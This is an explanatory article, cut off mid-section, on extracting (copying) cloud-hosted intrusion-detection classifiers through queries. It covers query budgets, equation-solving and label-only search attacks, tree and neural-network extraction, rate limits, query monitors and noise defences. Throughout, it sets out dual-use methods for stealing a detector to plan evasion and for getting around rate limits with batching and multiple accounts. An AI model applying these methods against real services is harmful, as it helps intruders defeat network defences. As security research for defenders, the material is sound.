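# Copying a Cloud-Hosted Intrusion-Detection Classifier Through Queries: How Many Are Needed and What Raises an Alarm

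## What it means to copy a classifier by querying it

A network intrusion detection system is software that monitors the traffic on a computer network and flags connections that look like attacks. Many of these systems contain a classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples to sort its inputs into classes, here usually "benign" and "attack". A company can run the classifier on its own machines or rent one in the cloud, in which case it sends descriptions of its traffic to a provider and gets verdicts back. The renter never sees the numbers inside the classifier, but each verdict is an example of how it behaves, and someone who collects enough of them can train a second classifier that behaves much like the first. Researchers call this model extraction, or model stealing.

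How many verdicts a client needs to copy the classifier, and whether anyone notices before the copy is finished, depend on easily overlooked details, starting with exactly what the client sends.

### One connection, from traffic to answer

Suppose a laptop fetches a page from a web server, and the two machines exchange 40 packets over three seconds. A sensor on the network condenses those packets into a flow record, a single line that gives the connection's addresses, ports, protocol and duration, and the number of packets and bytes sent each way. The record omits most of what the packets contained. Software then turns the record into a feature vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The duration becomes 3.0. The protocol is a category, so it becomes a row of zeros with a single 1. The classifier takes the vector as input and returns an answer.

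*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr et al., 2016) writes this chain as f(ex(M)), where M is the raw input, ex is the feature extraction and f is the classifier. A client can supply input at either stage. In a direct query, the client computes the features itself, submits them as a vector x and receives f(x). In an indirect query, the client submits M and the service computes the features, and the client may not know how.

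With direct access to an intrusion detector, a client can submit any vector, including one that no real connection could produce, such as a flow of zero packets and 5,000 bytes. With indirect access, the client has to produce traffic, or a recording of traffic, that yields the intended features. Feature extraction is also generally many-to-one, as Tramèr and colleagues point out. Two different connections can produce the same vector and get the same answer, which wastes the second query. A query count measured with direct access is therefore probably too low for an attacker who has only indirect access.

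Someone who only sends packets past the sensor has neither kind of access, because the verdict goes to the customer. They might notice that a connection was cut off, but this is a slow and noisy way to learn about the classifier. The relevant attacker is a customer of the service or someone who has obtained a customer's credentials.

### What comes back, and how the copy gets made

The hosted classifier is the target model and the copy is the surrogate. Many papers call the target the "victim" or "oracle" and the surrogate the "substitute model". *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the forms an answer can take. A hard label gives only the class, such as "attack". A soft label adds confidence scores, such as 0.93 for attack and 0.07 for benign. Some image services also return an explanation that marks the parts of the input that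 most influenced the classification.

Soft labels reveal more than hard labels. Scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both become the hard label "attack", but the 0.51 also shows that the flow is close to the classifier's decision boundary, where a small change would change the label. In 2016, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned high-precision confidence values along with the class, according to Tramèr and colleagues, who extracted models they had trained on the Amazon and BigML services.

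The copying itself is ordinary machine learning. The attacker gathers N inputs, sends them to the target, stores each input with its answer, and trains a surrogate on the pairs. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Distributed Computing Environments*, put the training step as a minimisation. Writing f̂ for the surrogate, the attacker looks for the f̂ that makes this sum as small as possible:

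Σ ℓ( f̂(xᵢ), f(xᵢ) ), summed over the N queries

Here ℓ is a loss function, which measures how far the surrogate's output is from the target's. In extraction, the surrogate is trained on the target's answers, including its mistakes, instead of on correct answers from a person or a trusted data set as in normal training.

The attacker ends up with a model that behaves like the target but may have very different parameters. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) explain why queries can't recover the exact parameters of common neural networks. Multiplying one neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c and dividing its outgoing weights by c changes the network's parameters but leaves its outputs exactly the same, so no series of queries can tell the two versions apart.

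### The standard definitions

The usual reference for terms in this field is *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from NIST, the US standards agency. The latest final edition is Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025). NIST published a draft successor under the same title on 9 November 2026 (Hamin, Vassilev, Oprea and two others, 2026) and is taking comments until 18 December. The draft builds on the earlier editions, and NIST (2026) announced it as focused on attacks on agentic systems, meaning AI that takes actions as well as giving answers. The 2025 definitions stand until NIST finalises the draft.

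Vassilev and colleagues classify model extraction as a "privacy compromise", explaining that the field uses "privacy" for the confidentiality of models as well as of personal data. Their glossary defines extraction as an attack that "extracts details of the model architecture and/or parameters". Read strictly, this is narrower than what most researchers study. A surrogate can be a different type of model and still reproduce the target's verdicts, so an attacker can get a working copy, which is what matters for an intrusion detector, without learning any of the original's parameters.

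The attacker needs "query access", the ability to submit inputs and receive labels or confidences, which any customer of a cloud service has. The taxonomy sorts attacks by what the attacker already knows, which is everything about the system in a white-box attack, little or nothing beyond the answers in a black-box attack, and something in between in a gray-box attack. Zhao and colleagues treat extraction from cloud services as mostly black-box. For intrusion detectors, that label can understate what the attacker in an experiment knows. Vassilev and colleagues count an attack as gray-box when the attacker has data distributed like the training set or knows the feature representation, and they single out cybersecurity as a field where knowing the features is important. An experimenter who splits one public data set in two, trains the target on one half and queries it with the other gives the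 attacker both similar data and the feature representation.

### Why anyone would want the copy

The most obvious motive for copying a classifier is to save money. Cloud providers typically charge per query, but a client who has extracted the model can classify everything afterwards for free, so extraction pays off once the client's future queries would have cost more than the extraction did. Tramèr and colleagues add a second motive, learning about the training data, because attacks that infer what a model was trained on often work better when the attacker has a copy of the model. An intrusion detector's training data may include records of real organisations' traffic, which such attacks could reveal.

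The last motive they list is evasion, and they give network anomaly detection, spam filters and malware filters as examples. Someone planning a break-in can test thousands of variations of the attack on the surrogate, offline, at no cost and unobserved, then send only a version that the surrogate labels benign. Vassilev and colleagues remark that extraction is often a step toward other attacks and seldom the end goal. That seems right for an intrusion detector, since an undetected intrusion is likely to be worth much more than the fees a thief could save.

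What counts as a good copy depends on the attacker's motive. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish attackers motivated by theft, who want a model that does the job well, from those doing reconnaissance, who want one that matches the target closely, including its errors.

### Fidelity, accuracy and a misleading 99%

Two formulas capture the difference. Take N test inputs, let yᵢ be the true class of input xᵢ, and let the square bracket count as 1 when the statement inside it holds and as 0 otherwise. In the form that Oliynyk and colleagues give:

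Accuracy = (1/N) Σ [ f̂(xᵢ) = yᵢ ]

Fidelity = (1/N) Σ [ f̂(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ) ]

Accuracy is how often the surrogate is correct, and fidelity is how often it agrees with the target. If the target is wrong on 5% of flows and the surrogate is never wrong, the surrogate has an accuracy of 100% and a fidelity of 95%. That surrogate would suit a thief who wants a working detector. An attacker planning to evade the target would be missing the errors they would find most useful, because the surrogate catches the attacks that the target misses. Such attackers also care about transferability, which is the share of altered inputs fooling the surrogate that also fool the target.

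Both formulas are averages over a test set, so the choice of test set can change the result. Tramèr and colleagues measured agreement separately on held-out real records and on vectors drawn uniformly from the whole feature space. When they copied a small neural network using 1,112 queries, the surrogate agreed with the target on 98.17% of the real records and 94.32% of the random vectors. Neither test suits an intrusion detector very well, because random vectors mostly describe traffic that could not exist and real traffic is nearly all benign.

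That second fact can make a worthless copy look excellent. Say the target flags 100 of 10,000 flows as attacks. A "copy" that answers "benign" every time, whatever the input, agrees with the target on the other 9,900, which is a fidelity of 99%. It has learned nothing. Other copies reach the same 99% in quite different ways:

| Surrogate | Overall fidelity | Agreement on the 100 flows the target flags | Agreement on the 9,900 it passes |
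|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "benign" | 99% | 0% | 100% |
| Flags 50 of the 100, plus 50 others | 99% | 50% | 99.5% |
| Flags all 100, plus 100 others | 99% | 100% | 99.0% |

So a study of a copied intrusion detector should give the agreement for each class separately, as the two right-hand columns do.

It should also give the detection rate at a fixed, very low false-positive rate, which is the share of benign flows that a detector wrongly flags. On a network with a million benign flows a day, a rate of 1% produces 10,000 false alarms daily and even 0.1% produces 1,000, more than most security teams could investigate. Vassilev and colleagues mention this need for very low error rates as a particular difficulty of machine learning in security. To compare the two models, the experimenter adjusts the surrogate's threshold until its false-positive rate equals the target's, then measures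 the share of real attacks each one catches. This works even if the target returns only hard labels, since most surrogates produce their own scores. The detection rate does not replace per-class agreement, because two models can catch the same share of attacks without catching the same attacks.

A claim that some number of queries is enough to copy a classifier is of little use without the type of access, the type of label, the attacker's starting data and the measure of success. Published work often omits some of this information. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 47 papers on stealing image classifiers, the most studied kind of target, and found that many reported too few of the relevant measures and only a small fraction spelled out their threat model. Only a small share of the attacks could be compared with one another.

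### The query budget

The query budget is the number of queries the attacker can make. It depends on price, time, the risk of getting caught, and the provider's rate limit, which caps how many queries one client may send in a given period. Zhao and colleagues write the attacker's constraint as N ≤ B, where B is the total budget. They write the provider's rule as Rate(Q, t) ≤ B(t), meaning that the queries Q arriving within a time window t must stay within the allowance for that window. A rate limit alone therefore slows the attack but doesn't cap the total number of queries.

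An attacker who needs 5,000 labels from a service that allows 1,000 calls a day needs five days to collect them. Without the limit, 5,000 queries sent one after another would take roughly 8 minutes at Amazon and 42 at BigML, based on the delays Tramèr and colleagues measured of about a tenth of a second and half a second per query. Google's minimum charge in 2016 was 50 cents per 1,000 queries, so 5,000 would have cost 2.50 dollars. Those are old prices for general-purpose services, and a specialised security product may well charge more. Even so, the rate limit looks like a far tighter constraint than price at small query counts, and it becomes severe at large ones, where a million labels would take 1,000 days, or close to three years.

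The arithmetic assumes that each call carries one input and that each party has one account, and a provider has to check both. The services that Tramèr's team reviewed accepted batches. At 100 flows per call, 1,000 calls a day yield 100,000 labels, so a limit has to count inputs to be effective. A party with five accounts gets its 5,000 labels in one day. Security researchers call such accounts Sybil identities, and Zhao and colleagues list distributed querying among the ways around rate limits.

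### Two different alarms

A provider can also watch for extraction in progress. A query monitor examines the stream of queries and raises an alarm when it looks abnormal, for instance because the inputs are unlike what normal customers send. Researchers have built several of these monitors, including PRADA. A recent one, *FlowGuard* (2026), is meant for intrusion detectors in energy systems, although its evaluation used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs.

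The output of an intrusion detector, unlike that of an image classifier, can also raise an alarm. When the detector labels a query "attack", an operator who investigates attacks may see that verdict, depending on the set-up. If the queries arrive as live traffic through a sensor, a flagged query probably looks like any other incident. If a client submits feature vectors to a prediction interface, the verdict may go only to the client and to a log that nobody reads.

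A query monitor can raise an alarm when the classifier doesn't, and vice versa. A long run of artificial vectors could set off the monitor even if the classifier labels every one of them benign. Recordings of well-known attacks, mixed into ordinary traffic, might look natural enough not to set off the monitor but still produce repeated "attack" verdicts from the classifier.

The second alarm also makes it harder for the attacker to collect enough "attack" verdicts without being noticed. Suppose again that the target flags 1% of ordinary traffic. An attacker who sends 5,000 ordinary flows gets about 50 "attack" verdicts, or ten a day at the rate limit above. The operator may not notice these, but 50 examples are not much to learn the attack class from. If the attacker instead picks queries so that half come back as "attack", the surrogate has 2,500 examples to learn from, but the operator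 is more likely to notice 500 flagged flows a day.

Vassilev and colleagues warn that motivated, well-resourced attackers can get around both query limits and the detection of suspicious queries. For example, an attacker can spread queries across several accounts so that a per-client monitor records fewer from each. This does less to hide the flows that the detector itself flags. The same 5,000 queries still produce 2,500 flagged flows however many accounts the attacker uses, and an operator who counts across accounts will see all of them.

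## Mathematical results: how many queries are enough

Each mathematical result on extraction gives a number of queries that is enough to copy one type of classifier, from one type of answer, to within a stated error. These results are narrower than the question a security team would ask. The counts range from a few dozen to many millions, depending mostly on whether the service returns confidence scores and whether the attacker can choose the inputs.

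### With scores, each query is an equation

Logistic regression is one of the simplest classifiers in common use. It multiplies each of the d features by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and squashes the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

f(x) = σ(w·x + β), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The attacker wants the d weights in w and the bias β. The squashing function σ has an inverse, ln(p/(1−p)), so anyone who receives the probability p can compute w·x + β. Because the attacker chose x, each query gives a linear equation in which only the weights and the bias are unknown. There are d+1 unknowns, so d+1 equations determine them, provided that none of the equations follows from the others.

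Take a detector with two features, x₁ for failed logins and x₂ for duration, both rescaled. The attacker sends three queries:

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Probability of "attack" returned | ln(p/(1−p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | β = −0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.8176 | 1.5 | w₁ + β = 1.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.1824 | −1.5 | w₂ + β = −1.5 |

So β = −0.5, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1, and the attacker has the whole model. The queries (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) would not have been enough. They give totals of −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the third is predictable from the first two, so the attacker learns only that the weights satisfy w₁ + w₂ = 1. Using fewer than d+1 queries also leaves infinitely many models that fit the answers, so d+1 queries are necessary as well as sufficient.

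Tramèr and colleagues tried this on two-class logistic regression models that they had trained on public data sets. Copying a model took 41 queries on average and 113 at most (the largest data set, on mushrooms, has 112 features), and every copy agreed with its target on every input tested. The number of queries does not depend on how much data the target was trained on. No query depends on an earlier answer, so the attacker can send them all in one batch. A detector that names the type of attack has more than two classes, and with c classes there are c(d+1) parameters to find. Using as many queries as parameters again gave perfect copies, and the largest model took 650 queries.

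### With labels only, the attacker has to search

If the service returns only "attack" or "benign", the attacker can no longer set up these equations, because each answer shows only which side of the decision boundary the input lies on.

In the simplest case, a detector uses one feature, scaled from 0 to 1, and flags everything above an unknown threshold. The attacker first queries 0.5. If the answer is "attack", the threshold is below 0.5, so the attacker next queries 0.25, and so on. Each answer halves the interval that can contain the threshold, so seven answers shrink it to less than 1/100. This method, binary search, takes about log₂(1/ε) queries to reach a precision of ε. With N random queries, the interval's average length is about 2/N, so shrinking it to 1/100 takes around 200 queries.

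The same search works on the two-feature detector above, which flags a flow when 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 is positive. The label flips at x₁ = 0.25 when x₂ is held at 0, and at x₁ = 0.75 when x₂ is held at 1. One unit of x₂ cancels half a unit of x₁, so w₂ is −½ of w₁, and the first flip shows that β is −¼ of w₁. The attacker can't learn more than these ratios from labels, because doubling all three numbers changes no label. The two searches take seven queries each, or 14 in all, compared with three when the detector returns scores. With d features there are d ratios to find, so the total is roughly d·log₂(1/ε).

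This line of work goes back to *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005), whose abstract names both intrusion detection and spam filtering. The attacker starts with one input that the classifier flags and one that it passes, then changes the flagged input to match the other, one feature at a time, until the label flips. This takes at most d queries for d features and identifies a feature that matters. A binary search on that feature finds the boundary, and a search along each remaining feature gives its weight relative to the first. Lowd and Meek proved that this method finds every weight to within a factor of 1 + ε, using a number of queries that grows polynomially with the problem's size. The method took about 2,050 queries on average when Tramèr's team ran it, some 50 times as many as equation solving.

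Lowd and Meek wanted to find the smallest change that gets a malicious input past the filter, which can be easier than copying the classifier. Flow records have yes/no features, such as whether the protocol is TCP, with no values in between to search. Lowd and Meek showed that if all the features are of this kind, even deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the label is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time method is known. Yet they also showed that a polynomial number of queries is enough to find an evading input that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes, if all changes count equally. Needing many queries to copy a classifier therefore doesn't guarantee that it is hard to evade.

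### Random examples against chosen ones

Classifiers with a flat boundary, such as logistic regression without its scores, are called halfspaces. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, set out the two standard bounds for them. A learner with random labelled examples needs on the order of

(d/ε)·log(1/ε) + (1/ε)·log(1/δ)

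of them to get the error down to ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Theorists call this a PAC bound, for "probably approximately correct". The second term is usually small and the table below leaves it out. A learner who chooses which inputs to have labelled needs only on the order of d·log(1/ε), at least when the inputs follow one of several well-behaved distributions.

The gap arises because random queries rarely reveal the mistakes of a surrogate that is already accurate. When a surrogate is wrong on 1% of inputs, about 99 of every 100 random examples only confirm what it already predicts. A query placed near the suspected boundary is informative almost every time.

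For a detector with 40 features, the formulas give:

| What the attacker gets | Formula | Error of 1% | Error of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | d + 1 | 41 | 41 |
| Labels for chosen inputs | d·log₂(1/ε) | 266 | 532 |
| Labels for random inputs | (d/ε)·log₂(1/ε) | 26,600 | 5.3 million |

The theory omits constant factors and doesn't specify the base of the logarithm. With natural logarithms, the values in the 1% column would be 41, 184 and 18,400. So only the orders of magnitude mean much, though the last two formulas differ by a factor of 1/ε in any base.

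No method that uses only labels can do much better than the middle row. Each label from a two-class detector carries at most one bit of information, and specifying 40 weights to one part in 100 takes about 40 × log₂(100), or 266 bits, so an attacker needs at least about 266 labels. The bottom row is a guarantee that holds even for awkward data, and real data often needs fewer examples.

The 1% column is too lenient for an intrusion detector that flags 1% of traffic, since even a worthless copy that always answers "benign" meets it. An attacker would probably want an error closer to 0.01%. Moving to that column doubles the number of queries needed with chosen inputs but multiplies the number needed with random ones by 200. At 1,000 queries a day, the copy would then take less than a day with chosen inputs and more than 14 years with random ones. An attacker who can only replay recorded traffic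 is therefore in a much weaker position than one who can submit any vector.

The two bounds also use different measures of error, so the comparison is a bit rough. For random examples, ε is the share of inputs the copy gets wrong. Algorithms that make up their own inputs usually use geometric error, the distance between the true and recovered weight vectors after both are scaled to length 1. If inputs were spread evenly in all directions, a geometric error of 0.01 would mean disagreement on about 0.3% of them. Real traffic comes in clusters, and a cluster on the boundary could make the disagreement much larger. Chandrasekaran and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures are often not directly correlated.

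### Extraction as active learning

Researchers studied learning from chosen inputs long before companies rented out classifiers. In active learning, the learner chooses which inputs to have labelled, normally because paying a person to label them is expensive. Some versions restrict the learner to real examples from a pool or a stream, while query synthesis lets it invent inputs.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues treat model extraction as query synthesis, in which a learner invents inputs and requests their labels. If a query-synthesis algorithm reaches an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ after q queries, then an attacker can extract any model of the same class with the same error bound, probability and number of queries. To prove this, they have the attacker run the algorithm with the cloud service as the labeller. A classifier labels invented inputs as easily as any others, although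 they might confuse a human annotator.

Every improvement in query synthesis therefore also improves extraction, and the limits carry over too. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite a result by Sanjoy Dasgupta that the number of labels an active learner needs ranges from about log(1/ε) to about 1/ε, depending on the target. In the bad cases, such as a detector that flags only one small region of the feature space, choosing the inputs gains almost nothing. Until a query happens to land in that region, every answer is "benign" and the attacker has no pair of differently labeled inputs to search between. An attacker who already has one flow that the detector flags, as Lowd and Meek assume, does not have this problem.

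To estimate the cost of extraction in practice, Chandrasekaran's team trained halfspaces on public data, ran query-synthesis algorithms against them locally, and priced the queries at Amazon's rate of $0.0001 each. For images of handwritten digits, with 64 features, 900 queries reduced the geometric error to 0.0001 and would have cost $0.09. The formula d·log₂(1/ε) gives 850 queries, so the constants it omits make little difference in this case. On a breast cancer data set, Lowd and Meek's older method used more than 900 queries and left an error of 0.162, while the newer algorithm needed 400 for an error below 0.0001.

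The set-up favours the attacker in one respect, because the program stopped when its copy was close enough to the true weights, which a real attacker doesn't know. The team also tried stopping when the copy no longer changed, and reports similar query counts.

#### When the answers are noisy

An obvious defence is to give some wrong answers on purpose. Suppose that the service flips each label with probability ρ, independently every time. The attacker can send each query many times and take the majority answer. Proposition 1 in the paper bounds the cost. If q queries are enough without noise, then with noise it is enough to make

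(8 / (1 − 2ρ)²) · q · ln(q/δ)

queries, with a failure probability of at most 2δ. With q = 900, ρ = 0.4 and δ = 0.01, this comes to around 2,300 repetitions of each query, or two million queries in all.

Algorithms designed for noise need far fewer queries than plain repetition. With 40% of labels flipped, the one the team implemented recovered the 64-feature halfspace to the same precision with 36,546 queries, for $3.65. That is about 40 times the noise-free cost but still trivial. A detector that got 40% of its answers wrong would be useless to its paying customers. Taking a majority vote over repeated queries works only if the service adds fresh noise each time. If it stored its first answer and returned that every time, repetition would reveal nothing.

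Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested a defence in which the amount of noise depends on the input. The service, as proposed by Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang, keeps a family of slightly different halfspaces, all accurate, and picks a new one at random for every query. The halfspaces all agree on inputs far from the boundary, but close to it the answer is nearly a coin toss. Efficient algorithms, which place most of their queries close to the boundary, failed against this defence.

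A much cruder method succeeded. The attacker draws random points in all directions, multiplies each point by its label (+1 or −1), and averages the results. The average points in roughly the direction of the weight vector, because the errors cancel out. This took up to 10,000 queries for a geometric error of about 0.1 and about ten million, which would cost $1,000, for an error of 0.001. The defence doesn't prevent extraction, but it raises the attacker's cost from the cheap row of the table toward the expensive one. It also gives customers unreliable answers on borderline flows.

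Noise also weakens extraction when the service returns numbers. Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) give the example of a linear function of d inputs, which an attacker can recover completely from d exact answers. If the service adds independent noise to each answer, the attacker needs on the order of 1/ε answers to reduce the expected squared error to ε. Much like Chandrasekaran's team, they conclude that independent noise is a weak defence and that effective perturbations have to depend on the queries.

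#### Curved boundaries

A support vector machine with a kernel can have a curved boundary, so the halfspace bounds don't apply directly. Chandrasekaran and colleagues give measurements for this case but no theorem. Their attacker trains a rough surrogate, generates many random inputs, sends the one for which the surrogate's prediction is least certain, retrains, and repeats. The attacker picks these points locally, which uses no queries. Tramèr's team had also retrained on uncertain points but used many queries to search for the boundary.

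| Data set | Earlier method: queries (accuracy) | New method: queries (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 11,301 (98.5%) | 1,001 (94.5%) |
| Breast cancer | 1,101 (99.3%) | 119 (96.4%) |
| Adult income | 10,901 (97.0%) | 48 (98.2%) |
| Diabetes | 901 (98.5%) | 166 (94.8%) |

The paper describes this as a 5-fold to 224-fold improvement. The 224-fold figure comes from the income data, and the other three ratios lie between 5 and 12. On those three data sets, the new copies were three to four percentage points less accurate, so part of the reduction in queries came from stopping at a worse copy.

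### Trees, one path at a time

Many detectors that work on flow records use decision trees. A tree sends each input through a chain of tests, such as whether the flow has more than 40 packets, and each chain ends in a leaf that gives the answer. Because a tree has no smooth formula to solve for, Tramèr and colleagues used the confidence values that BigML returned. These values often differed from leaf to leaf, so the label and confidence together could identify the leaf an input had reached.

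Suppose a TCP flow of 50 packets reaches leaf A. The attacker resubmits it with 0 packets and then with 100, changing nothing else, and both times gets a different tag from the original. The tree must therefore test the packet count. Using binary search, the attacker finds that the tag changes at 40 and at 60, so leaf A requires more than 40 packets and at most 60. The attacker then varies the protocol and every other feature in the same way. This yields all the conditions for leaf A, as well as inputs that reach other leaves. The attacker repeats the process from each of those inputs until no new leaves turn up.

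The team tested this path-finding on eight public trees, which they downloaded from BigML and queried locally. Copying a tree with 26 leaves took 1,722 queries and copying one with 318 leaves took 101,057, and both copies were perfect. The method is less accurate when leaves share a tag. One tree had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct tags, and its copy agreed with it on 92% of held-out records and 86% of random inputs. BigML also accepted queries with missing features, and returned the value at the node where the tree needed a missing feature to continue. This let the attacker map the tree from the top down, which cut the queries for the 318-leaf tree from 101,057 to 29,609.

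Copying a tree takes more queries without any tags. Chandrasekaran's team used an active-learning method in which the attacker goes through a pool of inputs and is more likely to request an input's label when two almost equally good trees disagree about it. On the income data this took 244,188 queries, about 13 times as many as path-finding. The copies were about as accurate as their targets on most data sets, but the paper doesn't measure whether they gave the same answers. On one data set the target was right 52.1% of the time and the copy 73.1%. If both figures come from the same test records, the two models disagreed on at least 21% of them.

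Path-finding also fails on random forests, because many trees vote and the answer no longer identifies a single leaf. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) presents a way to copy both trees and forests exactly if the service explains its decisions with counterfactuals. A counterfactual is the most similar input that would have received a different answer, for example "this flow would have been benign with 38 packets".

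The attacker starts with the whole feature space and queries its centre. For example, with two features between 0 and 1, the centre is (0.5, 0.5). If the nearest counterfactual is (0.5, 0.4), only the second feature differs, so the model has a boundary at 0.4 on that feature, and the attacker splits the space there. The attacker repeats this on each piece, stopping when a piece contains no counterfactual, because all of it then has the same label. Once no pieces remain, the copy provably agrees with the target everywhere, which training a surrogate on examples cannot guarantee.

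Khouna and colleagues' worst-case bound is 2·(s₁+1)(s₂+1)…(s_m+1) − 1 queries, where sᵢ is the number of thresholds on feature i. With five thresholds per feature, the bound is 71 queries for two features and about 121 million for ten. They also prove that no method that keeps dividing up the space in this way has a lower worst-case ratio of queries used to queries an all-knowing attacker would need.

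In experiments, the attack needed far fewer queries than the worst case, and orders of magnitude fewer than path-finding on the same trees. For forests, the number of queries grew more slowly than the number of nodes, because large forests contain a lot of redundancy. But the forest experiments used a single data set with five features, while a flow record may have dozens. The attack also requires the service to return the exact nearest counterfactual and to let the client restrict the search to a chosen region, and an ordinary explanation feature might do neither.

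Other kinds of explanation are just as revealing. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 attacks that use explanations. The most extreme case is a service that returns gradients, which show how the output responds to a small change in each feature. For a linear model, the gradient is the weight vector, so one query replaces 41.

### Neural networks

Equation solving also works on small neural networks when the classifier returns scores, but the equations are no longer linear and the attacker has to solve them approximately. Tramèr's team copied a network with 20 hidden neurons and 2,225 parameters. The copy agreed with the original on 98.17% of held-out records after 1,112 queries and on 99.96% after 11,125, or five queries per parameter.

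Cryptographers have tried to recover the parameters themselves (up to rescalings that no query can detect), which is a stronger goal than agreement. They work on networks of ReLU neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive ("on") and zero otherwise ("off"). While no neuron switches between the two, the whole network behaves like a linear function. An attacker who sees exact numerical outputs can move along a straight line through the input space and look for sudden changes in slope, which occur where a neuron switches. Enough of these points fix the neuron's weights, except for the sign, which determines which side of the switch is "on".

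Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov showed in 2020 that a neural network's parameters can be recovered with a polynomial number of queries, although finding the neurons' signs took exponential time in general. Their largest target had a single hidden layer of 128 neurons and about 100,000 parameters. In 2024, Canales-Martínez and co-authors removed the exponential step and recovered a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.25 million parameters. Both attacks need raw outputs to 64-bit precision, which few services would return. This history comes from *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024), which addresses the much harder case where the service returns only labels.

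An attacker who sees only labels cannot measure the slopes directly. The first attempt at this setting, by Chen and co-authors in 2024, worked only on networks with at most four hidden neurons. Carlini and colleagues attacked much larger networks by using the shape of the decision boundary. In a ReLU network, the boundary consists of flat pieces and bends where a neuron switches on or off. The attacker finds a point on the boundary, follows the flat piece until it bends, and uses the bend as evidence about that neuron. They report recovering 935,370 parameters from an image classifier with 832 neurons in four hidden layers, using polynomially many queries and polynomial time. The previous method would have needed 2²⁵⁶ steps on the same network.

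Later papers have qualified that result. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, point out that in the experiments on trained networks, the program that recovered the signs had access to the target's internals. Those experiments tested the principle, but the complete attack had not yet run on a trained network from labels alone. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) raises the more basic objection that label-only extraction isn't always polynomial. Some neurons are on for almost every input, and a single one can block the attack until the attacker finds an input that switches it off. Such inputs are rarer in deeper networks, so the time needed to find one can grow exponentially.

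Ito and colleagues then carried out what they believe is the first complete label-only extraction of trained deep networks. Their method recovers the signs from boundary points the attacker has already collected, so that step usually needs no extra queries. The targets were small, with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons. The copies gave the same label as the targets on more than 98% of 100,000 test inputs, but those inputs were random noise rather than images, so the result is weak evidence of agreement on realistic data. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) makes another slow step, sorting the boundary points by neuron, several orders of magnitude faster, which reduces computing time but not the number of queries.

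A polynomial number of queries can still be very large. A label from a ten-class model carries at most 3.3 bits. If the 935,370 parameters were arbitrary numbers and the attacker wanted each to three digits, or about ten bits, any method would need at least about 2.8 million labels. An intrusion detector can be far smaller. One with 40 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and a single output has about 6,850 parameters. By the same calculation, copying it would take at least about 68,500 two-class labels, or ten weeks at 1,000 a day. A surrogate that only has to behave like the target on ordinary traffic doesn't need every parameter, so it may take fewer labels.

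### What the counts assume

In nearly all of these results, the attacker knows the model class in advance. Chandrasekaran's attacker knows that the target is a halfspace, and Ito's knows the number of layers and neurons. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that an attacker without this knowledge collect one set of answers, fit each plausible type of model to it, and keep whichever fits best. That is reasonable for random queries. Queries that an algorithm chose for learning a halfspace are less reusable because they cluster where a halfspace would be uncertain, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues warn that such data can mislead an attacker who fits a different kind of model. Cryptographers have also started to study extraction without knowing the architecture. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) does this for the convolutional networks common in image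 recognition.

The low query counts also depend on choosing inputs freely. Binary search on a flow's byte count requires holding the packet count fixed while varying the bytes, which is easy with direct queries. Lowd and Meek note that their search fails with indirect queries. Tramèr's team found that retraining a surrogate on uncertain points still worked for linear models, with little loss of accuracy.

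Finally, the target has to stay the same while the attacker queries it, but providers retrain detectors on new attacks. Suppose an update changes the two-feature detector's bias from −0.5 to 0 after the attacker's second query. The third answer now gives a total of −1 instead of −1.5, so the attacker computes w₂ as −0.5, half its true size. The attacker sees no sign of the error, because three independent equations in three unknowns always have a solution, and would need a fourth query to find the contradiction. Forty-one queries fit easily between two updates, but 26,600 queries at 1,000 a day take almost four weeks, and their labels could come from several different models.

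## Mathematical results: learning when some queries raise an alarm

The standard bounds count every query equally. With an intrusion detector, however, an "attack" verdict may bring in an operator, while a "benign" one won't. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critique of research on evasion attacks, lists rate limiting, block lists and human intervention as responses that a "bad query" can trigger in such systems.

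### A threshold among 100 steps

Suppose a detector looks at one feature, the number of failed logins in a minute, which ranges from 1 to 100. It flags every count at or above a threshold that the attacker doesn't know. The threshold may be any of the 100 counts, or the detector may flag none of them, which makes 101 possibilities. Binary search finds the right one in at most seven queries, because seven yes/no answers can distinguish 2⁷ = 128 cases. In the worst case, the detector flags nearly all of those queries.

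Now suppose the operator cuts the attacker off at the first flagged query. The attacker has to start at 1 and go up one step at a time, because if they skipped some counts and were flagged, they couldn't tell exactly where the threshold was. This takes up to 100 queries.

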